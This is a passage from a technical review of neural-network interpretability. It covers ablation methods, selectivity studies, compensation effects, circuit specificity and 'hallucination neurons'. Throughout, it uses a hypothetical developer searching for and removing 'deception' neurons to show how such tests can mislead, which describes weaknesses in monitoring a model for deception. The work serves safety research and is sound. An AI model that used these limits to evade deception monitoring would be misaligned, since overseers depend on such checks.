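Recent studies have not found one trend that holds across current models. Even counting silent neurons requires a researcher to decide how small an activation counts as "off", because modern models typically use activation functions that don't produce exact zeros (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied models trained to keep most neurons at exactly zero. On average, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active at a time, with clear differences between layers. The maximum was often more than ten times a layer's average and followed no consistent pattern across layers.

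On *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, middle layers such as 10 and 15 scored highest for interpretability. But each of the two measures behind the score uses only the most extreme latent's value, so the trend describes a layer's best latents and could be quite different for typical ones.

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) compared five models on medical questions, using saliency to estimate how much each layer matters to the output. Saliency was highest in the last layers of Gemma and its medical version, in the first layer of Qwen, and in layers 15 to 22 of GPT-OSS. Removing layers badly damaged the answers of the two Gemma models but did much less damage to those of the other models.

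*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) provides the most relevant result for safety. It tested interpretability methods on models deliberately trained to have particular behaviours, including one about Italian food and another about military submarines. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later layers for Italian food, and the reverse was true for submarines. A developer who chose a layer based on the Italian food results would therefore have chosen the wrong one for submarines. The *logit lens*, which reads a layer's activations as if they were the model's final output, found almost nothing at layer 7 of a 16-layer model and did much better at layers 14 and 15.

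### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Even if the deception detectors really are concentrated in the last third of the model, the developer might still be wrong to assume that this is the place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the equivalent assumption for facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

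They located each fact with *causal tracing*. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and checks how much of the probability comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

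If the probability rises to 0.46, the effect is about 0.5, and those layers seem to carry much of the information about the fact.

Next, they edited the model to give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of a single feed-forward layer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in layers with a strong tracing effect.

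Across 652 facts, a larger tracing effect at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

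ROME may have left little variation for tracing to explain, because its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most edits worked wherever the fact seemed to be. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

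Tracing and editing were most clearly linked in a task that copied the tracing set-up, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They interpret tracing as showing where a fact passes through the model, not where to change it. They still see value in tracing because it helped reveal the importance of the last token of a subject's name, and ROME works better when it targets that token. They tested short factual prompts and fairly small models, and they caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

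A layerwise count of labels is weaker evidence still about where to edit, because it involves no intervention on the model.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later examined whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and used probes to select the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This appears to be strong evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

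The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each produced the full effect, though none of the five had scored well on the probes. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not what it writes.

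If a developer steered the model away from deception by editing the last third of its layers, that would be evidence that edits there can control the behaviour. It would be evidence that deception is localised in those layers only if equally well-tuned edits to other layers failed.

### Choosing where to look and comparing checkpoints

A layerwise trend is still useful for deciding where to start. Labelling every neuron in a model is expensive, so someone looking for neurons that track a document's language or type could reasonably begin with the middle layers. The results for Italian food and submarines conflict, which is a good reason to sample early, middle and late layers when looking for a behaviour that nobody has located.

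Trends also help compare *checkpoints*, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. If the inputs, concept list, thresholds and scoring model stay the same, a change in the total is much more likely to reflect a change in the network. Zhou and colleagues did this for AlexNet's last convolutional layer and saw object and part detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Three repeats from different random starting weights ended with similar totals, which gives some idea of how much variation to expect by chance.

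The labels on individual neurons need checking as well as the total number of neurons with each label. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to recognise places, only 139 of the layer's 256 neurons kept their concept. One neuron changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and another from dogs to horses. A language model could likewise have 12 neurons labelled "deception" before safety training and 12 different ones afterwards.

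As in the rotation test, the total number of detectors can fall without the network losing an ability. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent.

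## What happens when selective neurons are removed

Counting selective neurons doesn't show whether the network needs them, so researchers usually switch some of them off and see what gets worse. For several years they disagreed about what this shows in image classifiers. The disagreement matters for safety because a developer who removes 12 "deception" neurons can misread the result whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

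### How ablation works

An ablation experiment has three steps. The researcher chooses some units, replaces their activity with another value, and measures how much worse the model does:

$$\Delta = \text{loss with the units ablated} - \text{loss of the intact model}$$

Researchers can choose the replacement value in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activity usually lies between 9 and 11 and is highest for pictures of dogs.

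- *Zero ablation* sets the activity to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the neuron's average, here about 10.
- *Resample ablation* uses the neuron's activity on another input chosen at random, such as 9.3.
- *Counterfactual ablation* uses its activity on a matched input, such as a picture of the same garden without the dog.

For this neuron, zero is far outside the range that later layers received during training. If the network then fails, the cause may be the strange value and not the missing information about dogs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm from a misleading replacement *spoofing*. To separate the two, they search for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

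$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{loss when the unit is fixed at } a\,\big]$$

Replacing a unit's activation with any constant removes all of its information about the input, so any additional damage from using a constant other than $a^*$ must be spoofing.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They replaced the output of each attention head or feed-forward block with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation and 18 percent as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

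Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons in image classifiers to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that ReLU neurons are often at exactly zero, while their mean may be a value they never take. For example, a neuron that is at 0 for 95 percent of inputs and at 8 for the rest has a mean of 0.4.

The choice of ablation method can also change which units look special. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. With mean ablation, removing either a group of "reasoning" heads or a group of "base" heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test hardly separated the groups.

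Removing a single neuron shows whether the network still works without it, while removing more and more neurons gives a curve of accuracy against the number removed. The results can differ sharply, because a network may still work after each of 100 neurons is removed on its own but fail when all 100 are removed together.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They compared the damage from each removal with the neuron's class selectivity. If the networks rely mostly on selective neurons, removing a more selective neuron should cause more damage.

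Removing more selective neurons mostly did not harm the networks more. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was -0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, although early layers accounted for almost all of this effect. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others. The results were similar with mutual information in place of selectivity.

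Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons in growing numbers and in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training pictures, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers then trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. The five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that networks that rely heavily on single neurons tend to generalise poorly. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying such neurons could mislead researchers. However, they had measured selectivity for whole classes, and cautioned that neurons selective for simpler features might behave differently.

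Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent.

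An invented example with ten classes shows how a large loss can disappear from the total. Each class has 100 test pictures, and the network classifies 60 of them correctly before the "bed" neuron is gone:

| Class | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 60 | 40 |
| Hotel room | 60 | 50 |
| Living room | 60 | 68 |
| Hospital ward | 60 | 67 |
| Nursery | 60 | 65 |
| Five outdoor classes | 60 each | 60 each |
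| All ten classes | 60% | 59% |

The network loses a third of its correct answers on bedrooms, yet overall accuracy falls by only one point, from 60 to 59 percent. Most of the gap between these figures comes from averaging over all the classes. The two damaged classes lose 30 correct answers out of 1,000, which alone would lower overall accuracy to 57 percent. Three other classes gain 20 correct answers, which brings it up to 59 percent. They can improve because the network has to choose one class for every picture. When the score for "bedroom" falls, the network correctly labels some living rooms that it used to call bedrooms.

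In the real network, the drop in overall accuracy seems to have been small much more because it was averaged over many classes than because other classes improved. The test set had 200 pictures per class, or 73,000 in all. If the reported drops are percentage points, the network misclassified 46 more pictures of youth hostels and 30 more of bedrooms, while the net loss over all classes was about 146 pictures. Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as slight and found no meaningful pattern in the classes that improved, although later papers say that gains in other classes cancel out the losses. A developer who removed 12 deception neurons and looked only at the average score on a broad benchmark could miss a large effect in the same way, since few of the questions would be likely to elicit deception.

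Many other neurons behaved like the bed neuron. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percent. The largest drop was 50 percent, for waterfalls. Some of the 365 classes will do worse by chance whatever is removed, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with randomly rotated directions. Removing these lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing real neurons did.

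Their results also agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing a more selective neuron tended to lower overall accuracy less, but lower accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a neuron's concept scores, which class would lose the most accuracy when that neuron was removed. They trained it on neurons from three copies of the network and tested it on neurons from two others. It was right 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. This is good evidence that concept labels carry information about a neuron's role, although the classifier was still wrong for about six neurons in ten.

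Removing several neurons had a larger effect than removing one. Zhou and colleagues picked neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 percent. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

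### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation can show that a trained network depends on a selective neuron, but not that a network has to learn selective neurons to perform well. The rest of the network learned its weights while the neuron was present, so it may depend on that neuron even though it might have performed just as well had it learned to spread the same function across many neurons.

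Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead of the finished network. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong classifications, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The second term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the average selectivity of the neurons, taken within each layer and then across layers. This term rewards selectivity when $\alpha$ is positive and penalises it when $\alpha$ is negative. With $\alpha = -1$, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so lowering selectivity reduces this part of the loss.

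They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting and left out the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its neurons stands for a class. Reducing selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and pictures | Average selectivity divided by | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | About the same as normal |
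| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | About 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity was much worse for accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell even at the smallest setting tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ it was only about 25 percent.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons, as a rotation would. The highest selectivity they found in any combination had also fallen. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, so the penalty may have moved some of the selectivity in those layers into combinations instead of removing it.

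Average selectivity is therefore no better a measure of ability than the number of detectors was in the rotation test. This result covers only class selectivity in image classifiers. It is an open question whether training could lower the number of "deception" neurons in a language model without reducing its ability to deceive.

It is odd that networks learn so many selective neurons if they don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation by tracking selectivity in a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

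Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network in three training runs, each starting the penalty at a different time. When the penalty applied from the beginning, accuracy was significantly lower throughout training. When it started at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as a normal one, and starting at epoch 1 gave similar results. Selectivity in those parts therefore seems to matter most in the first pass over the data. They suggest that the selective neurons in a finished network are largely left over from that period.

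This is compatible with the earlier result, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity from the start and sometimes gained accuracy, because Ranadive and colleagues used a penalty of $\alpha = -20$, far stronger than the one that helped ResNet18. At $\alpha = -1$, they saw little difference between the runs. The last part of the network is an exception to the idea that selective neurons are leftovers, because removing its most selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

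### Why removing an important neuron can change little

A network may hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to the same danger, and the model gives a warning if either is active. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other still triggers the warning, so each looks useless when tested alone. But removing both stops every warning.

*Dropout* encourages this kind of redundancy by switching off a random share of neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues found that digit-classification networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy as neurons were removed, up to about the share switched off in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy quickly. The researchers explain that copying information into a few extra neurons can protect a network, but dropout doesn't encourage more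 copies than are needed to withstand it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single removals identify such backups. It used GPT-2 Small on the task of naming who receives something, for which earlier work had identified backup attention heads. It scored each ranking of heads by the probability that a true backup ranks above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Rankings from single removals scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the value that replaced the removed head's output. Rankings that accounted for joint removals scored 0.94 to 0.97.

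Later layers can also make up for a loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and the later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output.

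McGrath and colleagues found two ways that later layers compensate for a removed attention layer. A later attention layer often added more to the answer's score than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was missing. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If a layer there adds 10 to the score for "baseball", removing it would lower the final score by only about 3.

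The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of such compensation. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it does little, since more important components may be more robust to removal. They removed whole layers, so their 70 percent figure is not an estimate for single neurons.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler account of compensation, and this one covers neurons. The researchers asked four language models whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Other units, mostly in later layers, pushed against that verdict even in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, these *counterweights* pushed back less, and with a large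 enough change they began to support the verdict.

A straight line described this well. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the main neurons' signal, a unit's contribution to the verdict is roughly

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and -1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. A counterweight with an own contribution of 1 and a slope $\gamma$ of -3 contributes -2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. A researcher who looked only after an ablation might think that a backup had switched on, but the unit followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

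Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question, with a one-word answer, and picked units whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. On the GPT-2 Small task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test were also counterweights. Their account may not cover every case of compensation, but they show that a model can appear to repair itself even though none of its parts behaves differently.

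Compensation has limits, though. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads involved in retrieval from Pythia-410M, one after another. With each removal, backup heads responded more strongly, and a second group of heads, which normally suppress copied words, suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, this suppression was almost gone, so weakening it further could compensate for little more. Removing heads one by one is more informative than a single removal because it can show when compensation is running out.

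### Why removing an unimportant neuron can do damage

Zero ablation can produce an effect that looks like a neuron's normal role but isn't. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Zero is further from 5 than 3 is, so setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement has. On the scale above, $\lambda$ is -4. For the false statement, the same ablation makes the correct signal four times as strong as normal. The ablation was meant to remove the neuron's information, but it instead sends a strong "false" signal whether the statement is true or false.

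Mean ablation is better on average, but when a neuron's activity barely differs between two paired statements, replacing it with a mean even slightly away from the midpoint of the two values is a large change relative to that difference. In each case, the data determine the size of the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that researchers instead choose the size deliberately and test several.

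Removing neurons can also damage the model's general abilities. Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 20 percent of test questions, and removing 12 neurons lowers this to 5 percent. If the model now writes nonsense half the time, many of the answers that would have been deceptive are now nonsense. Removing 12 other neurons might have had the same effect.

Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle parts of Ranadive and colleagues' trained network lowered accuracy, but removing neurons in random order lowered it more. Without the random comparison, the first result would have looked like evidence that selectivity is important.

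An intervention can also change behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a combination of activations altered a model's output through a dormant pathway instead of the one that carried the feature. Other researchers dispute that interpretation. The paper also lists three choices that affect any such experiment but that researchers often leave unstated: the replacement value, the inputs it comes from, and the measure of performance.

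In a good test, researchers predict the result in advance and name an alternative hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of neurons that respond to curves in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If a network relies on these neurons, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should lower it more. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction spread over many neurons should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

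The developer could predict that removing the 12 deception neurons will reduce deceptive answers, that removing the most selective ones will have the largest effect, and that arithmetic and grammar will stay about the same. The experiment would also need to remove 12 random neurons from the same layers for comparison and test at least two replacement values. If removing the random neurons reduces deceptive answers just as much, the prediction has failed, even if the drop is large.

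### How specific circuits are in language models

The best recent test of this kind is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which studies circuits like the ones for verb agreement and state capitals. It tests whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task (*consistency*) and whether removing it harms that task more than others (*specificity*). It covers five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions.

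For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. To measure specificity, they compared the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average drop from removing each of the other five. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when its own circuit is removed and by an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is removed, the specificity gap is 2 points.

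They did all this for large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) and again for single neurons. Each cell gives the results of two methods for estimating a unit's effect:

| | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

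Circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the task's own circuit reduced performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. Many researchers would stop at this test. But removing another task's circuit often reduced performance just as much. In one Llama model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole feed-forward blocks. These may do general work that every task needs.

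Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Removing them damaged their own task far more than others, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples. The models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so each example's list holds at least 22,000, and only about a thousand of these typically belong to the task's circuit. A fixed list of neurons could therefore be important for a task and still leave out most of the neurons the model uses on a particular question. Latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

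Random and cross-task comparisons make this much stronger evidence than a single ablation, and the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. In one exception, removing the neuron circuit for naming who receives something left accuracy on that task unchanged. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of large components had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

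Neurons in larger models seem to show the same specificity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effect. They then replaced these neurons' activity with their activity on a version of the problem with a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

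This type of replacement can push a model towards a wrong answer as well as remove information, but Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation. Like Li and Subramani, they chose neurons by their effect on answers rather than by their labels. Removing neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on the remaining domains. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, the domain closest to deception, where the figures were 7.9 and 2.0 percent.

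## Neurons linked to hallucination and refusal

Several papers claim that a very small share of a language model's neurons accounts for a behaviour that matters for safety. If so, a developer could monitor a few dozen neurons instead of the whole model, or adjust them to correct the behaviour. Other researchers have since re-examined one such claim, about *hallucination*, in which a model outputs false statements as if they were fact.

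### The H-Neurons study

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time, never with a response such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the words that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

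At those words, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of vectors, one from each neuron. If $h$ is the whole output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$, the neuron's contribution is

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

For example, if the output is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the neuron adds (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, its contribution is 0.1. A neuron that adds (-0.3, -0.4) also scores 0.1. The measure shows how strongly a neuron affects its layer's output, but not whether it pushes towards a true or false answer.

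Gao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict hallucination from the contributions of all the neurons. The classifier gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$, adds up the weighted contributions and converts the total into a probability. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The second term is an *L1 penalty*, the same kind that keeps most latents in a sparse autoencoder at zero. Here it sets most neurons' weights to exactly zero. The researchers named the neurons with positive weights *H-neurons*, since more activity in them goes with more hallucination. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on equally many random neurons. The table gives the accuracy of both, in percent, with the H-neurons first:

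| Model | H-neurons per 1,000 neurons | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 vs 61.7 | 75.5 vs 59.4 | 91.1 vs 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 vs 61.1 | 69.5 vs 52.8 | 86.6 vs 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 vs 62.0 | 71.0 vs 56.0 | 71.9 vs 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 vs 65.2 | 72.0 vs 61.8 | 95.9 vs 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 vs 56.1 | 66.0 vs 52.9 | 43.1 vs 50.6 |
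| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 vs 68.4 | 74.3 vs 66.9 | 96.7 vs 69.6 |

The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Across these columns and a fourth set of questions, H-neurons did better than random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where accuracy was 50.6 percent with random neurons and 43.1 percent with H-neurons. In that model, 0.02 per thousand is only about nine neurons.

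This is good evidence that a few neurons can detect hallucination, but the random neurons are informative too. In Llama-3.3-70B, at most a few dozen random neurons scored 68.4 percent on general knowledge, where guessing would score 50. This 18.4-point gain is more than half of the H-neurons' gain over guessing, so information about hallucination must be spread well beyond the H-neurons.

The accuracy figures also come from test sets with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. If only 10 percent of a model's answers were hallucinated, a detector that classified 80 percent of each kind correctly would flag 26 out of 100 answers, and 18 of those 26 would be false alarms.

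Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still did much better than chance, so the signal seems to come from the original training on text.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues suggest that hallucination is one form of *over-compliance*, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the H-neurons' activity by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise in a question, adopting false information from the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and answering harmful requests.

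Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$, though not always steadily. In the smallest model, the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

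This experiment is weaker than the detection results. Gao and colleagues describe no control in which they scaled equally many random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to H-neurons. The test with false information in the prompt also doesn't clearly measure a fault. The benchmark scores answers based on the supplied text as correct, and the test uses that accuracy score as its compliance rate. Users often want a model to answer from a document they provide. None of the four tests measures whether the model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary factual questions. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

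### Transfer to other subjects

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and across six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. It scored each classifier by its *AUROC*, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one (0.5 for guessing).

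The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. Those trained on general knowledge scored 0.861 on that subject but between 0.510 and 0.634 on others. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions.

Some classifiers did much worse than guessing on a new subject. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict hallucination in one subject can predict correct answers in another. But both tasks require a verdict, so the classifier may simply have detected which verdict the model gave. For example, a neuron might fire whenever the model answers "yes". If "yes" is usually wrong on the code questions and usually right on the moral ones, a classifier that uses this neuron will do well on code and worse than chance on moral judgement,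 without having learned anything about hallucination.

The tasks differed in type as well as in subject. The financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and a wrong classification counted as a hallucination. The results are therefore a good reason not to trust a detector on a task it wasn't trained for, but they don't show that each field of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons.

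Vaddi and Vaddi also changed the neurons' activity in three of the models, using 200 new questions per subject. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). If all 3,600 questions count equally, this is about seven more wrong answers. Tripling the neurons' activity lowered the rate by 0.0006, and changing random neurons also had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are reliable markers of hallucination, but that such a small set doesn't control it. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier scaling experiment, which measured compliance rather than factual accuracy.

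### A replication with close correlates

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, studied Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. In Gemma, nine of the 348,160 neurons detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.811 on general knowledge questions, and eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions, but four reached only 0.628 on questions from web searches. Gao and colleagues' figure of 0.10 per thousand for the same model would be about 35 neurons. The share therefore fell by nearly three quarters when other researchers labelled the answers differently and set their own penalty.

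The effects of intervening were small. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Intact | H-neurons set to zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, general knowledge | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| Medical version, biomedicine | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Silencing neurons that supposedly promote hallucination made both models slightly less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate. Cavus and colleagues interpret the drops of 2.4 and 0.9 points as a causal effect beyond that of silencing random neurons. However, they tested significance only against the intact model, and silencing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points in Gemma. Accuracy also fell when they doubled the neurons' activity. This pattern looks more like a general disturbance than control over hallucination. They didn't test whether the intervention had damaged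 the models' other abilities, and they name this test as the most important next step.

Cavus and colleagues then tested whether the selected H-neurons were special. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of 22 had a near-substitute, meaning a neuron that the classifier had not selected but whose correlation with the H-neuron was stronger than 0.7. They don't report how often ordinary neurons have such close correlates, so H-neurons may not be unusual in this respect.

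Repeated selections agreed only moderately. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the average overlap (IoU) between the resulting lists of neurons ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the set of questions. No neuron appeared in their lists for all three sets. Vaddi and Vaddi changed only the random seed and found an average IoU of 0.467. Two lists of ten neurons with that IoU would share about six.

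A detector can transfer even between two sets of questions that share no selected neurons. For example, the classifier trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedicine.

### Why a sparse classifier makes arbitrary choices

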